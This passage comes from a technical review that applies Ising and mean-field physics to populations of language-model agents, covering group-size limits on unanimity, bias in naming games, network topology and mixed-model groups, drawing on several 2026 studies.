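It also leaves open how far the results depend on the prompt. De Nobili found in preliminary tests that rewording could dramatically change the balance between J and h. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) reports more stable behaviour in five frontier models, where paraphrasing did not change the response to one neighbour's opinion. However, this response did not predict what happened with several neighbours, and ranking the models by it could give the wrong order. A coupling measured in the group itself predicted this behaviour better.

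### Stronger models

No study seems to have measured critical exponents with stronger models. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested eleven models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B, in small groups. Agreement fell as the temperature setting rose, and Okawa interprets this as a transition rounded by finite size.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) came closest to testing exponents, though not critical ones. Qian fixed the predictions and success criteria before the runs. Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents chose among 16 positions while one incentive drew them towards a target and another drew them away. Qian predicted that their average distance from the target would vary as a power of the strength of each incentive, provided the agents stayed spread out. In all 72 runs the agents bunched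 together too tightly, so none of the nine conditions could test the prediction. The provider also doesn't let users set this model's temperature, so nobody can repeat De Nobili's temperature scan on it.

Frontier models can also be too consistent to show a transition. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) asked four models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to act as single Ising spins. Under a rule that rewarded agreement, every model joined the majority of its neighbours in all 256 queries. When Wang told them they were spins at a given temperature, they still always chose the more probable state, as spins would at absolute zero.

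An experimenter could supply the missing noise by replacing a fixed share of the answers with coin flips. Agents that otherwise always follow the majority would then form the majority-vote model, which has Ising exponents on a square lattice. But the rule in the prompt would produce that result, so it would reveal little about how the models behave without instructions to conform.

### A better test

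A decisive experiment would hold the bias at zero and vary the noise while keeping the model, prompt, memory and network fixed. Wang shows that the bias can be removed by redrawing the labels at random for every query, so that a preference for a word favours each state equally often. This makes the two states equivalent at every update, whereas a label swap that lasts for a whole run does not.

However, redrawing the labels turns the preference into noise. An agent's average response becomes ½[tanh(Jk + h) + tanh(Jk − h)]. With llama's values at the lowest temperature, four unanimous neighbours would shift this average by only 0.06, so the agent would side with them 53 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore needs a prompt or a pair of labels with little bias to begin with.

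Coin flips are a better source of noise than the language model's temperature setting, because changing that setting changes both J and h. *Physics of Agents* (2026) describes another option, varying the temperature of a fitted rule without changing the language model.

The number of model queries need not grow with the size of the lattice. On De Nobili's lattice, an agent's answer depends only on four neighbours with two states each, so there are 16 possible lists of neighbour states. Putting each list to the model 10,000 times would determine every response probability to within about 0.005. These 160,000 queries per temperature would give a table from which a computer could simulate lattices of any size without the model. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used tables of this kind for naming games with up to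 100,000 agents, each remembering its last five interactions. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, simulated 10,000 agents with rules fitted to the probabilities that models assign to their answers. A few direct runs at moderate size would still be needed to confirm that the table reproduces the behaviour of the real agents.

Larger lattices can give a much more precise Ising match than 1.75 ± 0.13. *Probing Criticality Using GMM-Based Potentials* (2026) obtains γ/ν = 1.7526 ± 0.0007 for a different two-dimensional model, using lattices 32 to 128 sites wide. It also estimates 1/ν in two ways, getting 0.995 ± 0.015 and 0.981 ± 0.011. The Ising value is 1. The exponent ν is independent of the ratio γ/ν, so an accidental match on both is much less likely than on one.

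The exponent estimates must also stop drifting as the system grows. *Two temperature scales in the Ising model on the {5,4} hyperbolic lattice* (2026) gives no exponent for this reason. Its curves for different sizes could be stretched to lie on top of one another, which usually indicates a critical point, but the amount of stretching had not settled into a power law even at the largest size.

The last step is to change a detail that should not affect the exponents. *Generalized BChS Model with Group Interactions* (2026) varies how many agents interact at once in a simple model of opinions. The threshold moved, but the exponents kept their mean-field Ising values, including β = 1/2 and γ = 1. For language-model agents, the corresponding change would be to reword the prompt or switch models. If the exponents still differed at zero bias, even as the groups grew, that would be evidence of different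 universality classes.

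## How large must a group of language-model agents be before its behaviour is predictable?

The size needed depends on what we want to predict. As a group grows, it becomes harder for all its members to agree, but easier to predict which of two options most of them will choose. These changes occur at sizes from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model, the options and how the agents communicate. Size can also change how strongly agents influence each other, which the theory of finite-size rounding leaves out. In the fully connected model, the coupling K is the same for ten units as for a thousand, but language-model agents may follow a majority less closely when the list of opinions is longer.

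### The limit on unanimity

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured how closely agents follow the majority in groups of 10 to 1,000. As in the later conformity study by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, agents updated one at a time after reading everyone else's opinion. The opinions were the letters k and z, which a program swapped at random between steps to cancel any preference a model had for one letter. For nine of the ten language models, the responses followed the tanh curve of the Curie-Weiss model, with the coupling K as the only parameter. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose agents leaned slightly against small majorities.

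In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, within ten updates per agent, while agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, K, De Marzo and colleagues' term for which is the *majority force*, fell once the group was large enough.

Unanimity requires a much larger K than order does. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent picks the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2K), so about Ne^(−2K) agents dissent at any time. This number falls below one when

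K > ½ ln N.

Above this line, the time a group takes to become unanimous grows as ln N, while below it the time grows exponentially with N, because several dissenters have to switch opinion at the same time. If K is 2, for example, about 2 per cent of agents dissent at any moment. A group of 100 would then be unanimous about an eighth of the time, and a group of 1,000 less than a hundred-millionth of the time.

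Even if K were constant, unanimity would therefore be limited to groups of up to about e^(2K) agents, or 55 for K = 2. If K falls as N grows, the limit is lower still. The critical group size is the N at which the measured K equals ½ ln N. The sizes in the table come from the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026, as reported in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The other columns follow from the fully connected model.

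| Model | Critical group size | K at that size | Typical majority at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000, possibly more | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested | Above 3.5 | Above 99.9% |

A group just past its limit is still highly ordered, and it would lose its majority only if K fell below 1. De Marzo and colleagues nevertheless describe large groups as unstable. In one simulation they started with 150 Llama agents and divided the group by opinion whenever both opinions remained after ten updates per agent. The group kept splitting until the pieces were small enough to agree; one had 25 members. Under this rule a single dissenter can split a group, so the simulation exaggerates how divided the agents were.

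The limits also depend on the prompt. Llama 3 responded very differently to two of the five wordings, and the tanh curve did not fit those responses well. Only one run tested how quickly 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents agree. Across models, the limit grew roughly exponentially with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. That fit leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its limit was too high to measure.

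The university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. The comparison is loose because the agents had no relationships and only read a list of letters.

### Reading the list or following it?

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that K falls because models become worse at detecting a slight majority in a long list. He repeated the measurement with the original prompt on six models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities at every size, and DeepSeek's chat model kept a K of about 1.9. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, K declined as the list grew. When Itkin then added the number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, K no longer declined.

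De Marzo and colleagues had already tested whether counting was the problem by giving each model a sequence of k's and z's and asking which letter was more frequent. In the harder version, one letter made up between 40 and 60 per cent of the sequence.

| Model | 51 letters | 201 letters | 501 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.5% correct | 79.5% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
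| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | 85% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.5% | 90% | 93% |

They conclude that counting errors do not explain the decline in K, because accuracy changes little with sequence length and GPT-3.5 Turbo counts well even though it barely follows majorities. GPT-4o and Llama do get slightly worse at counting as sequences get longer. The rounding of the scores suggests that each is based on about 200 sequences, in which case a drop of six points could easily be chance. The drop is also too small to explain the decline in K. If GPT-4o agents identified the majority this well and always joined it, a tanh curve would give a K of roughly 10 in a group of 51 and 6 or 7 in a group of 501, where unanimity requires only 3.1. In the opinion experiment, GPT-4o's K had already fallen to 2.2 at 80 agents.

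Itkin's results are consistent with this. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its accuracy did not decline as the list grew. This shows that GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when the prompt asks for it, though Itkin takes it as support for a limit in reading. The decline appears only when the model has to find the majority and also choose which opinion to support. Most likely, GPT-4o doesn't count reliably unless the question calls for counting. The limit would then come from how the prompt presents the group, and an operator could remove it by adding one line. The evidence is thin, because GPT-4o is the only model with a declining K that Itkin gave the tally.

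The two studies also define the critical size differently. Itkin places it where K falls to 1, and by this definition DeepSeek's agents have no limit. By De Marzo and colleagues' criterion, a constant K of 1.9 limits unanimity to about 45 agents. Both can be true, because a large group with K = 1.9 keeps a 97 per cent majority indefinitely but almost never becomes unanimous. The difference in definition also helps to explain why Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 instead of 80. He adds that his method overestimates K in small groups and that he does not expect his absolute sizes to match.

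Itkin's data suggest that a group may reach consensus even when K, measured near an even split, is below 1. He reports that agents always joined a 75 to 25 majority, however long the list. On a tanh curve with K = 1 they would join it only 73 per cent of the time, so the real curve must be shallow near an even split and much steeper further out. With such a curve, a large group that starts evenly split may stay split, but one that starts with a 75 per cent majority will move to full agreement. An experimenter who starts every run from an even split would miss the second outcome.

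Itkin is right that neither limit is a critical point in the sense used for magnets. One of his reasons, that no correlation length diverges, is weak, because the ordinary Curie-Weiss transition occurs on a complete graph, which has no distances and therefore no correlation length. A better reason is that the average opinion does not change sharply at K = ½ ln N, where the expected number of dissenters passes one.

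The decline in K also makes exponents harder to measure. Finite-size scaling compares groups of different sizes at the same coupling. If a longer list weakens the coupling, a fit across sizes mixes this effect with the usual rounding of the transition in finite groups. Giving agents the tally would remove the problem for GPT-4o, but its agents would then follow majorities so closely that the noise would have to come from elsewhere, such as coin flips.

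### Which option wins

Because De Marzo and colleagues cancelled the bias, either letter was equally likely to win at any group size. When agents have even a slight preference, larger groups are more predictable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a version of the naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each choose one of two words at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and knows nothing about the rest of the population.

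The study covered four models and eleven pairs of words with social associations. In large groups, a table of response probabilities replaced the language model, as in the work of Passaro and colleagues. For every model and pair, one word won more often as the group grew, until it won every run that reached consensus. For instance, with GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72.0 per cent with 10, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

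The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama 3.1 agents were enough for "short" and "tall", while QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, needed about 10,000 agents for "Black" and "White". The trend towards certainty also appeared when agents could briefly justify their choices.

A group does not always settle on the word that a single agent prefers. Llama agents initially favour "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". The four models have almost the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi-4 groups settle on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". An operator therefore can't predict the outcome from a single agent's first answer, even when the group is large enough to make the outcome certain.

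It is possible to predict it from the agent's responses to every possible memory. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Flint and colleagues describe a very large population with one equation for each state:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term removes agents whose memories change, and the double sum adds those that arrive in state k. An encounter has four possible outcomes, because each of the two agents says one of two words. An agent remembers between zero and five encounters, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states.

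These equations don't include N or any randomness, so a population that starts with empty memories always reaches the same outcome. Flint and colleagues examined what happens when a few agents depart from a consensus. For most models and word pairs, either only consensus on the winning word is stable, or consensus on either word is stable but a population that starts with empty memories reaches the winning one.

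In some cases, though, a large group predictably fails to agree. With "less" and "more", consensus on either word is unstable for Llama, so large populations keep using both. Large Llama groups also sometimes fail to settle on "old" or "young".

The fully connected model suggests why the threshold sizes differ so much. Near an even split, a bias h adds to the majority's pull, so m changes at a rate of about (K − 1)m + h per round, while chance contributes fluctuations of order 1/√N. Conformity then amplifies whichever is larger. The bias decides the outcome reliably only when N is well above

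(K − 1)/h².

With K = 2, the threshold size is 100 agents for a bias of 0.1 and 10,000 for a bias of 0.01. A tenfold difference in bias between word pairs would therefore produce a hundredfold difference in threshold size. The agents in the naming game have memories and more complicated responses, so this is only a rough guide.

### When the winner is a matter of luck

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied a simpler naming game with no points for matching. One agent says a label and another adds it to its memory. In Tanaka's model, each agent has a probability of using each label, and a listener shifts its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the label it hears. If no agent has a preference, the average probability of using a label is equally likely to rise or fall, but random choices accumulate until one label takes over. Tanaka calls this *memetic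 drift*, after genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads through a population by chance.

A slight preference h for one of two labels gives it a probability of winning of about

1/[1 + exp(−Nh/α)].

Luck mostly decides the outcome in groups smaller than a crossover size of about α/h, and bias mostly decides it in larger groups. If α is 0.2 and h is 0.01, the crossover size is 20 agents, and the favoured label would win about 60 per cent of runs with 8 agents and practically every run with 800. In Tanaka's runs of GPT-4o with the labels "Dog" and "Cat", either label could win among 8 agents, while "Cat" won consistently among 800. When messages carry several labels, each listener gets a better sample of the speaker's tendencies, and the crossover size is inversely proportional to the number of labels per message.

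Agents that merely copy one another are at K = 1, the margin between order and disorder. Nothing pulls the group towards its current majority there, so it takes longer to decide, and even a weak preference has time to affect the outcome. When agents conform more strongly, the group can settle on a majority that arose by chance before the preference has much effect. This is why the crossover size grows only as 1/h for copying but as 1/h² for conformity.

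Flint and colleagues' win rates fit the conformity estimate better than they fit Tanaka's formula. The win rate was 72.0 per cent with 10 agents and 98.1 per cent with 100. If early fluctuations follow a bell curve, the bias is 0.58 times as large as a typical fluctuation with 10 agents and 2.07 times as large with 100. This ratio grows by a factor of 3.6, close to the √10 ≈ 3.2 that the conformity estimate predicts. Tanaka's formula predicts that the logarithm of the odds grows tenfold, but it grows by a factor of 4.2. This comparison covers only one model and one pair of words.

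The time to reach consensus also differs between the games. Tanaka found that the number of interactions grew roughly as N², as expected at the margin, for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 in groups of 2 to 32 choosing among three labels. In the game with points, the typical time grows as ln N rounds, or about N ln N interactions, for groups of intermediate size. GPT-4o took part in both studies, so the exponent seems to depend on the rules and the prompt as well as the model.

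Tanaka's data are too limited to establish the exponent precisely. Each group size had only five runs, each capped at 30N interactions, and the average included only runs that reached consensus. Leaving out unfinished runs makes larger groups appear to reach consensus faster than they do.

### The number of communities

Adding agents doesn't always make a population's average more predictable. Itkin tested this by fitting a formula to DeepSeek's decisions in EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. He then gave populations of these simulated households a common economic signal in one of three ways: every household saw the true value, each saw it with an independent error, or all households in a community saw it with the same error. He compared the population's average decision with a prediction based on one average household.

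For spending, the prediction error shrank as 1/√N, where N is the number of households, whether households saw the true signal or saw it with independent errors. When households in the same community shared an error, adding households stopped reducing the prediction error, which shrank only as 1/√B, where B is the number of communities. In this respect, a million agents in 25 communities are about as unpredictable as 25 independent agents. Itkin could remove most of the error by modelling each community separately, but this requires knowing what each community sees.

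Independent errors do not always cancel. A household's decision whether to work depends on the signal in a strongly nonlinear way, so the average response to many scattered signals differs from the response to the average signal. The prediction error for this decision levelled off at 0.018. Itkin calculates that adding households stops improving predictions beyond about 29 households for the work decision and about 25,000 for spending.

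Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. In 12 of them, the error from communities persisted as the population grew, and modelling the communities separately removed most of it. Separate modelling removed less of the error for GPT-4o mini. However, Itkin chose the size and pattern of the errors, so the test shows how shared errors would affect a population but not how common they are. That depends partly on whether agents built on the same base model make the same mistakes.

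### Which real populations are fully connected?

Agent populations in 2026 include teams of dozens, single runs of about 1,000 agents, and millions of personal assistants. All of these are larger than the smallest thresholds in these studies, but only the millions of assistants are clearly above the largest. A threshold measured on a complete graph, or with random pairs, applies only if the real agents interact in a similar pattern.

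A team of dozens can be fully connected if every member posts to one channel and reads all of it. Llama 3 and GPT-4o agents stopped reaching unanimity at group sizes in this range, although the newest models in Itkin's test showed no such decline. In a team this small, chance can also determine which of two equally good options is chosen, so two identical teams may adopt different conventions.

But small populations aren't always fully connected. Smallville, a simulated town, had 25 language-model residents, and an invitation to a party reached 13 of them by word of mouth. In Itkin's reconstruction, the invitation reached about 11 residents when each had around six acquaintances, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. The result depended heavily on the number of acquaintances, which he had to assume.

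A complete graph of 1,000 agents is possible but wasteful. If each line of the list takes five tokens (the word fragments that models process), one query takes 5,000 tokens, and a round in which every agent updates once takes 5 million. With a million agents, one query would take 5 million tokens and a round 5 trillion.

*Building MCP-native hierarchical AI scientist ecosystems* similarly argues that in teams of research agents, the number of possible interactions grows as the square of the number of agents, and important updates get lost among the rest. It recommends an explicit structure for assigning tasks, sharing results and resolving conflicts. A run of 1,000 agents with such a structure is closer to a set of linked teams than to one large group. How well the mean-field description holds for such networks is a separate question.

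Agents can still behave as if they were fully connected when they all read the same summary. OASIS, a simulation of social media with up to a million agents, can show every agent the same ranking of popular posts or select posts by each agent's interests. In Itkin's reconstruction, the average-agent prediction became almost exact under the shared ranking as the population grew. Selecting posts by interest created communities, and the prediction error then depended on the number of communities.

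A personal assistant that mostly handles one user's messages and purchases does not see what millions of other assistants chose, but it may share a product ranking or news feed with them. For such a population, the number of independent rankings and feeds is probably a better guide to predictability than the number of assistants.

The tasks studied are also much simpler than most real work. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo says that his agents had no memory, stakes or correct answer, and that he would expect goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That may not hold when the agents' interests conflict. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for games in which individual gain undermines the common good, then simulated users adopting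 the more successful agents. Larger populations were more likely to settle into a poor outcome for everyone.

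## Does the mean-field description survive networks and mixed models?

A single population average is usually not enough to predict how agents on a network behave. Mean-field theory can still work if it accounts for how many contacts each agent has, but it can fail when agents keep meeting the same few neighbours. The theory extends easily to groups of different models, although the direct tests of that extension have used only three agents at a time.

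### One rule for 10,000 communities

*Physics of Agents* tests whether an Ising-like rule can predict the behaviour of agents that exchange arguments instead of bare votes. The researchers ran about 10,000 communities of 32 agents, each community on one of four small models. The agents answered either two-option mathematics problems or political statements they could agree or disagree with. For the political statements, each agent played a different person, with a given age, politics and temperament. For the mathematics problems, each had seen the worked solution to a different problem. Over eight rounds, every agent sent its neighbours its answer and one reason. Links were friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt told each agent whether it tended to agree or disagree with the source of each message.

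In the notation used for De Nobili's lattice, the fitted rule is

½ ln[P(+1)/P(−1)] = h_i + J₊S₊ + J₋S₋.

Here S₊ is the sum of the states of agent i's friendly neighbours, S₋ is the same sum for its unfriendly neighbours, and h_i is a bias computed from the agent's persona and the question.

Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts no change would look accurate. The researchers therefore calculated separate scores for agents that switched and agents that stayed, for each of the two opinions, and averaged the four scores. Always predicting no change scores 50 per cent on this measure. On new questions and new random networks, the fitted rule scored 75 to 86 per cent when predicting the next round, and 61 to 77 per cent when predicting all eight rounds from the opening votes.

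A mean-field version, which ignores who is linked to whom, usually did much worse than the full rule. Unfriendly links explain only part of the gap, because an agent's own neighbours matter even when every link is friendly. On a square lattice with only friendly links, the mean-field version scored 65 per cent on political statements and 71 per cent on mathematics for GPT-4o-mini, while the full rule scored 93 and 95 per cent.

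These scores measure how well a rule predicts individuals, and a rule can predict groups better than individuals. Simulations with the full rule reproduced how often communities kept, lost or reversed their initial majority, with an average error of about 3 percentage points on mathematics and 5 on politics. Identical communities often ended differently when the researchers reran them, so no rule could have predicted every outcome.

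### Coupling and bias in the fit

| Model | J₊, mathematics | J₋, mathematics | J₊, politics | J₋, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.52 | 0.09 | 1.50 | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.88 | About 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 0.16 |

Every J₊ in the table is above 0.44, the square-lattice threshold that De Nobili's agents never reached. Most J₋ values are also positive, so agents lean slightly towards neighbours they supposedly disagree with. Only GPT-4o-mini, on political statements, clearly moves away from these neighbours. The two kinds of link therefore act mostly as random-strength disorder.

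The personas act as a random field, which looks weak in these data. A version of the rule with biases but no neighbours scored close to 50 per cent for three of the models and about 60 per cent for Gemma. But the researchers had kept only the questions on which agents varied their answers most when asked repeatedly. This selects questions with small biases, so personas may matter much more on ordinary questions.

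A second fit to the mathematics data used separate couplings for correct and incorrect neighbours. For GPT-4o-mini, a friendly neighbour had a coupling of 1.61 when its answer was right and 1.46 when it was wrong. An agent with one correct and one incorrect friendly neighbour therefore has a net pull of about 0.15 towards the correct answer. This breaks the symmetry between the two answers as a common bias would, even if no agent prefers either answer at the start.

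### Why a good fit does not establish a universality class

The same local rule can produce different universality classes on different networks. Suppose J = 0.5 between neighbours, with no bias. A chain of such agents never orders. A square lattice does, and its transition is in the two-dimensional Ising class, while the transition on a well-connected random network has mean-field exponents. Personas act as a random field, and even a weak random field removes the order on an infinite square lattice.

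Accuracy also doesn't establish a critical exponent, and we can't estimate one from these data because almost all the communities were the same size. The researchers did look for a transition by dividing the right-hand side of the fitted rule by a temperature and finding where N times the variance of |m| peaked. They call this peak a finite-size analogue of a transition. On average, the communities were on the ordered side of the peak for every model and type of question.

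Even that may be an overstatement, because agents that don't interact can produce a similar peak. For example, 32 independent agents with a common bias all agree at low temperature, so |m| hardly varies. N times the variance of |m| is 0.37 at high temperature, where the agents choose at random, but reaches about 0.83 at intermediate temperatures. This peak stays below 1 for any number of agents, whereas a peak at a critical point grows as a power of N. Running the fitted rule on larger networks would distinguish the two cases without querying a language model again.

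### Two in ten and twenty in a hundred

The fitted rule adds up neighbours, so it assumes agents respond to a count, whereas the fully connected model assumes they respond to a fraction. Both fit equally well if all agents have the same number of contacts, but their predictions differ on most networks.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested which description is right. They placed 1,000 agents, each running the small model Mistral 7B, on networks and had each decide whether to share a political post. The prompt gave only the post, the number of accounts the agent followed and how many of those accounts supported it. Sharing was permanent, but an agent that declined decided again whenever another of its contacts shared the post.

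An agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. The table gives the point at which sharing becomes more likely than not, across the four posts.

| Contacts | Fraction needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

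An agent's response therefore depends on both the number and the fraction of its contacts. As the number of contacts grows almost eightfold, from 20 to 152, the number needed only roughly doubles or triples, so an agent with many contacts responds to a smaller fraction of them. De Marzo and colleagues also found that the response depends on group size, but in their experiments most models followed a majority less closely in larger groups.

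The content of the post matters most for agents with few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time, compared with at most 23 per cent for each of the other three posts.

### When the prediction works

Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each post, number of contacts and number of sharers. Let f(m, k) be the resulting probability of sharing when m of k contacts have shared. Because an agent gets a new chance each time m rises, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

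F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)][1 − f(2, k)]…[1 − f(m, k)].

If f were 0.1 at each of the first five steps, F would be 0.41. An agent that follows this rule behaves exactly as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at the start and shared once m reached it. So identical agents act like the units with different fixed preferences in the driven random-field model, and the network can show the same kind of avalanche.

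The mean-field calculation follows a random link and asks for the probability q that the agent at its end has shared. If a fraction ρ₀ of agents share at the start, then

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ_k (k p_k/⟨k⟩) A_k(q),

where p_k is the fraction of agents with k contacts. A_k(q) is the average of F over the possible numbers of sharers among the agent's other k − 1 contacts. The factor k appears because a random link is more likely to lead to an agent with many contacts. The cascade stops at the smallest solution for q.

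This theory predicted the full simulations well on sparse and denser random networks and on a network with large hubs, including the initial fraction at which a small cascade became a large one. The predictions were least accurate near the tipping points, where finite size smooths the jump. Two posts also spread slightly earlier than predicted. Some agreement was inevitable, because the agents had no memory and saw only the variables that Baumann and Starnini measured.

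Predictions failed when they left out the number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses over all the degrees (numbers of contacts) in a network and gave every agent the resulting curve. On the network with hubs, only 11 per cent of agents had ten or more contacts, but they made up 94 per cent of the average because it counted each degree once, however many agents had it. The averaged curve wrongly predicted that almost any starting fraction would set off a large cascade. On the sparsest network, the average was too low for the gun-rights post. It gave a sharing probability of 0.45 when one of an agent's three contacts had shared, instead of the measured 0.82, and failed to predict a cascade that reached about 73 per cent of agents.

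A response measured in one large group usually gave even worse predictions. It predicted that the post would spread everywhere when applied as a fraction and hardly at all when applied as a count. De Marzo and colleagues' curves from fully connected groups may therefore be of little use for predicting behavior in a network whose members have only a few contacts each.

Errors in the measured response matter most near a tipping point, because each extra share triggers almost one more share on average, as in the avalanches of the random-field model. Averaging over degrees causes no error on a network where every agent has the same number of contacts. When Baumann and Starnini made the numbers of contacts more unequal while keeping the average at seven, the error rose from zero to between 0.17 and 0.30 of the population.

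### Does topology matter?

Two studies from October 2026 seem to contradict each other about network topology. Passaro and colleagues conclude that topology affects how fast consensus forms, sometimes whether it forms, and how easily a few agents can overturn it. Dhayalkar concludes that topology does not matter. Both studies simulated large populations with measured response rules, but they differed in almost everything else.

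| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a partner's choice of two words | State a probability that a claim is true |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 | Eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
| Population | 1,000 to 100,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
| Length | Up to 100,000 rounds | 30 rounds |
| Main outcomes | Speed, winner, consensus, resistance to committed agents | Average belief at the end |

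The two studies nearly agree on the final outcome. In Passaro and colleagues' study, 42 combinations of model and word pair reached consensus in every run, and in 40 of them the same word usually won on every network. In Dhayalkar's simulations, a network's connectivity and average number of links explained essentially none of the variation in final belief.

Dhayalkar's design makes this result likely. Each agent consults one random neighbour per round on every network, so the number of exchanges is always the same. Many of the models also drift in one direction as they exchange views. Each exchange between agents running the smallest Qwen model raised their average belief in false claims by about 0.25. At that rate, a population would go from doubt to near certainty in three or four rounds, regardless of who talked to whom. In real groups of 12 agents, changing the network moved the final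 belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The wording of messages also mattered much more than the network.

A final average can miss differences in how long agents take to reach consensus, which Passaro and colleagues also measured. On a random network where every agent had four neighbours, consensus took up to 12 times as long as in a fully connected population. With 16 neighbours, no QwQ word pair took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama was an exception, because sparse networks slowed consensus for some word pairs and sped it up for others.

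Mean-field theory fails most directly for Llama with the words "young" and "old". Large fully connected populations never agreed on either word, but populations on the four-neighbour network agreed in every run. When Passaro and colleagues kept four links per agent but redrew the partners before every interaction, none of the 300 runs at each size reached consensus. Agreement therefore required agents to keep the same few contacts. Permanent neighbours can settle on a word locally, whereas an agent whose partners keep changing meets a random sample of the population, as mean-field theory assumes. The effect is not general, because the pair "more" and "less" stayed mixed on all the large networks.

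The network also determines how many committed agents, which always say the same word, can overturn an established convention. On a network with large hubs, Passaro and colleagues found that the median share needed was 3 per cent of the population when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they occupied the least connected nodes. A mean-field population has no hubs, so it cannot show this vulnerability to a few well-placed agents. Dhayalkar found that up to 10 per cent of stubborn agents moved the average belief by at most 0.15, though they often prevented agreement. The two results are consistent, since 10 per cent is below the median for random placement.

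Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. They had 100 agents debate in pairs the statement that a ship remains the same after every part has been replaced, and varied how likely agents were to be linked to others with the same initial opinion. Llama 3.2 3B agents moved towards agreeing with the statement when links joined agents who initially disagreed, and stayed more divided otherwise. Gemma 3 4B agents hardly changed their opinions on any network.

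The network began to affect Gemma agents once the prompt also described their neighbours' opinions. When 10 per cent of agents initially agreed, that minority grew substantially if all links ran between the two camps, but not if a moderate share ran within them. A network can only affect agents that respond to their neighbours, so its importance depends on the coupling. Cau and colleagues used one network for each level of separation, so some of the differences between levels may come from the particular networks.

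Passaro and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that topology can matter, while Dhayalkar's results show that a strong shared drift can hide the effect of topology. An operator who only wants to know which answer a strongly biased population will reach may be able to ignore the network, but predicting how long agreement takes, or whether a few agents could reverse it, requires a map of the links.

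### Mixing models with different biases and strengths

Okawa extends the mean-field equation to several types of agent. If a fraction p_k of the population runs model k, with coupling K_k and bias h_k, then

m = Σ_k p_k tanh(K_k m + h_k).

This allows fixed differences in bias and in strength, but assumes every model follows the same kind of curve. Okawa estimated the parameters from groups of three identical agents running GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3, then used them to predict the behaviour of groups with one agent of each, and the predictions matched closely. As Okawa varied an artificial bias towards one of the answers, the final m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones.

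Okawa concludes that mixing models rounds the transition. But in a group of three, finite size already rounds any transition, and in a large, fully connected population, only biases that do not cancel out would round it.

Differences in strength and bias together can have another effect. Suppose half the agents have coupling K₁ and bias +h, and half have K₂ and bias −h. An even split is still a solution, but expanding the equation around it now gives a term

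½ tanh h sech²h (K₂² − K₁²) m².

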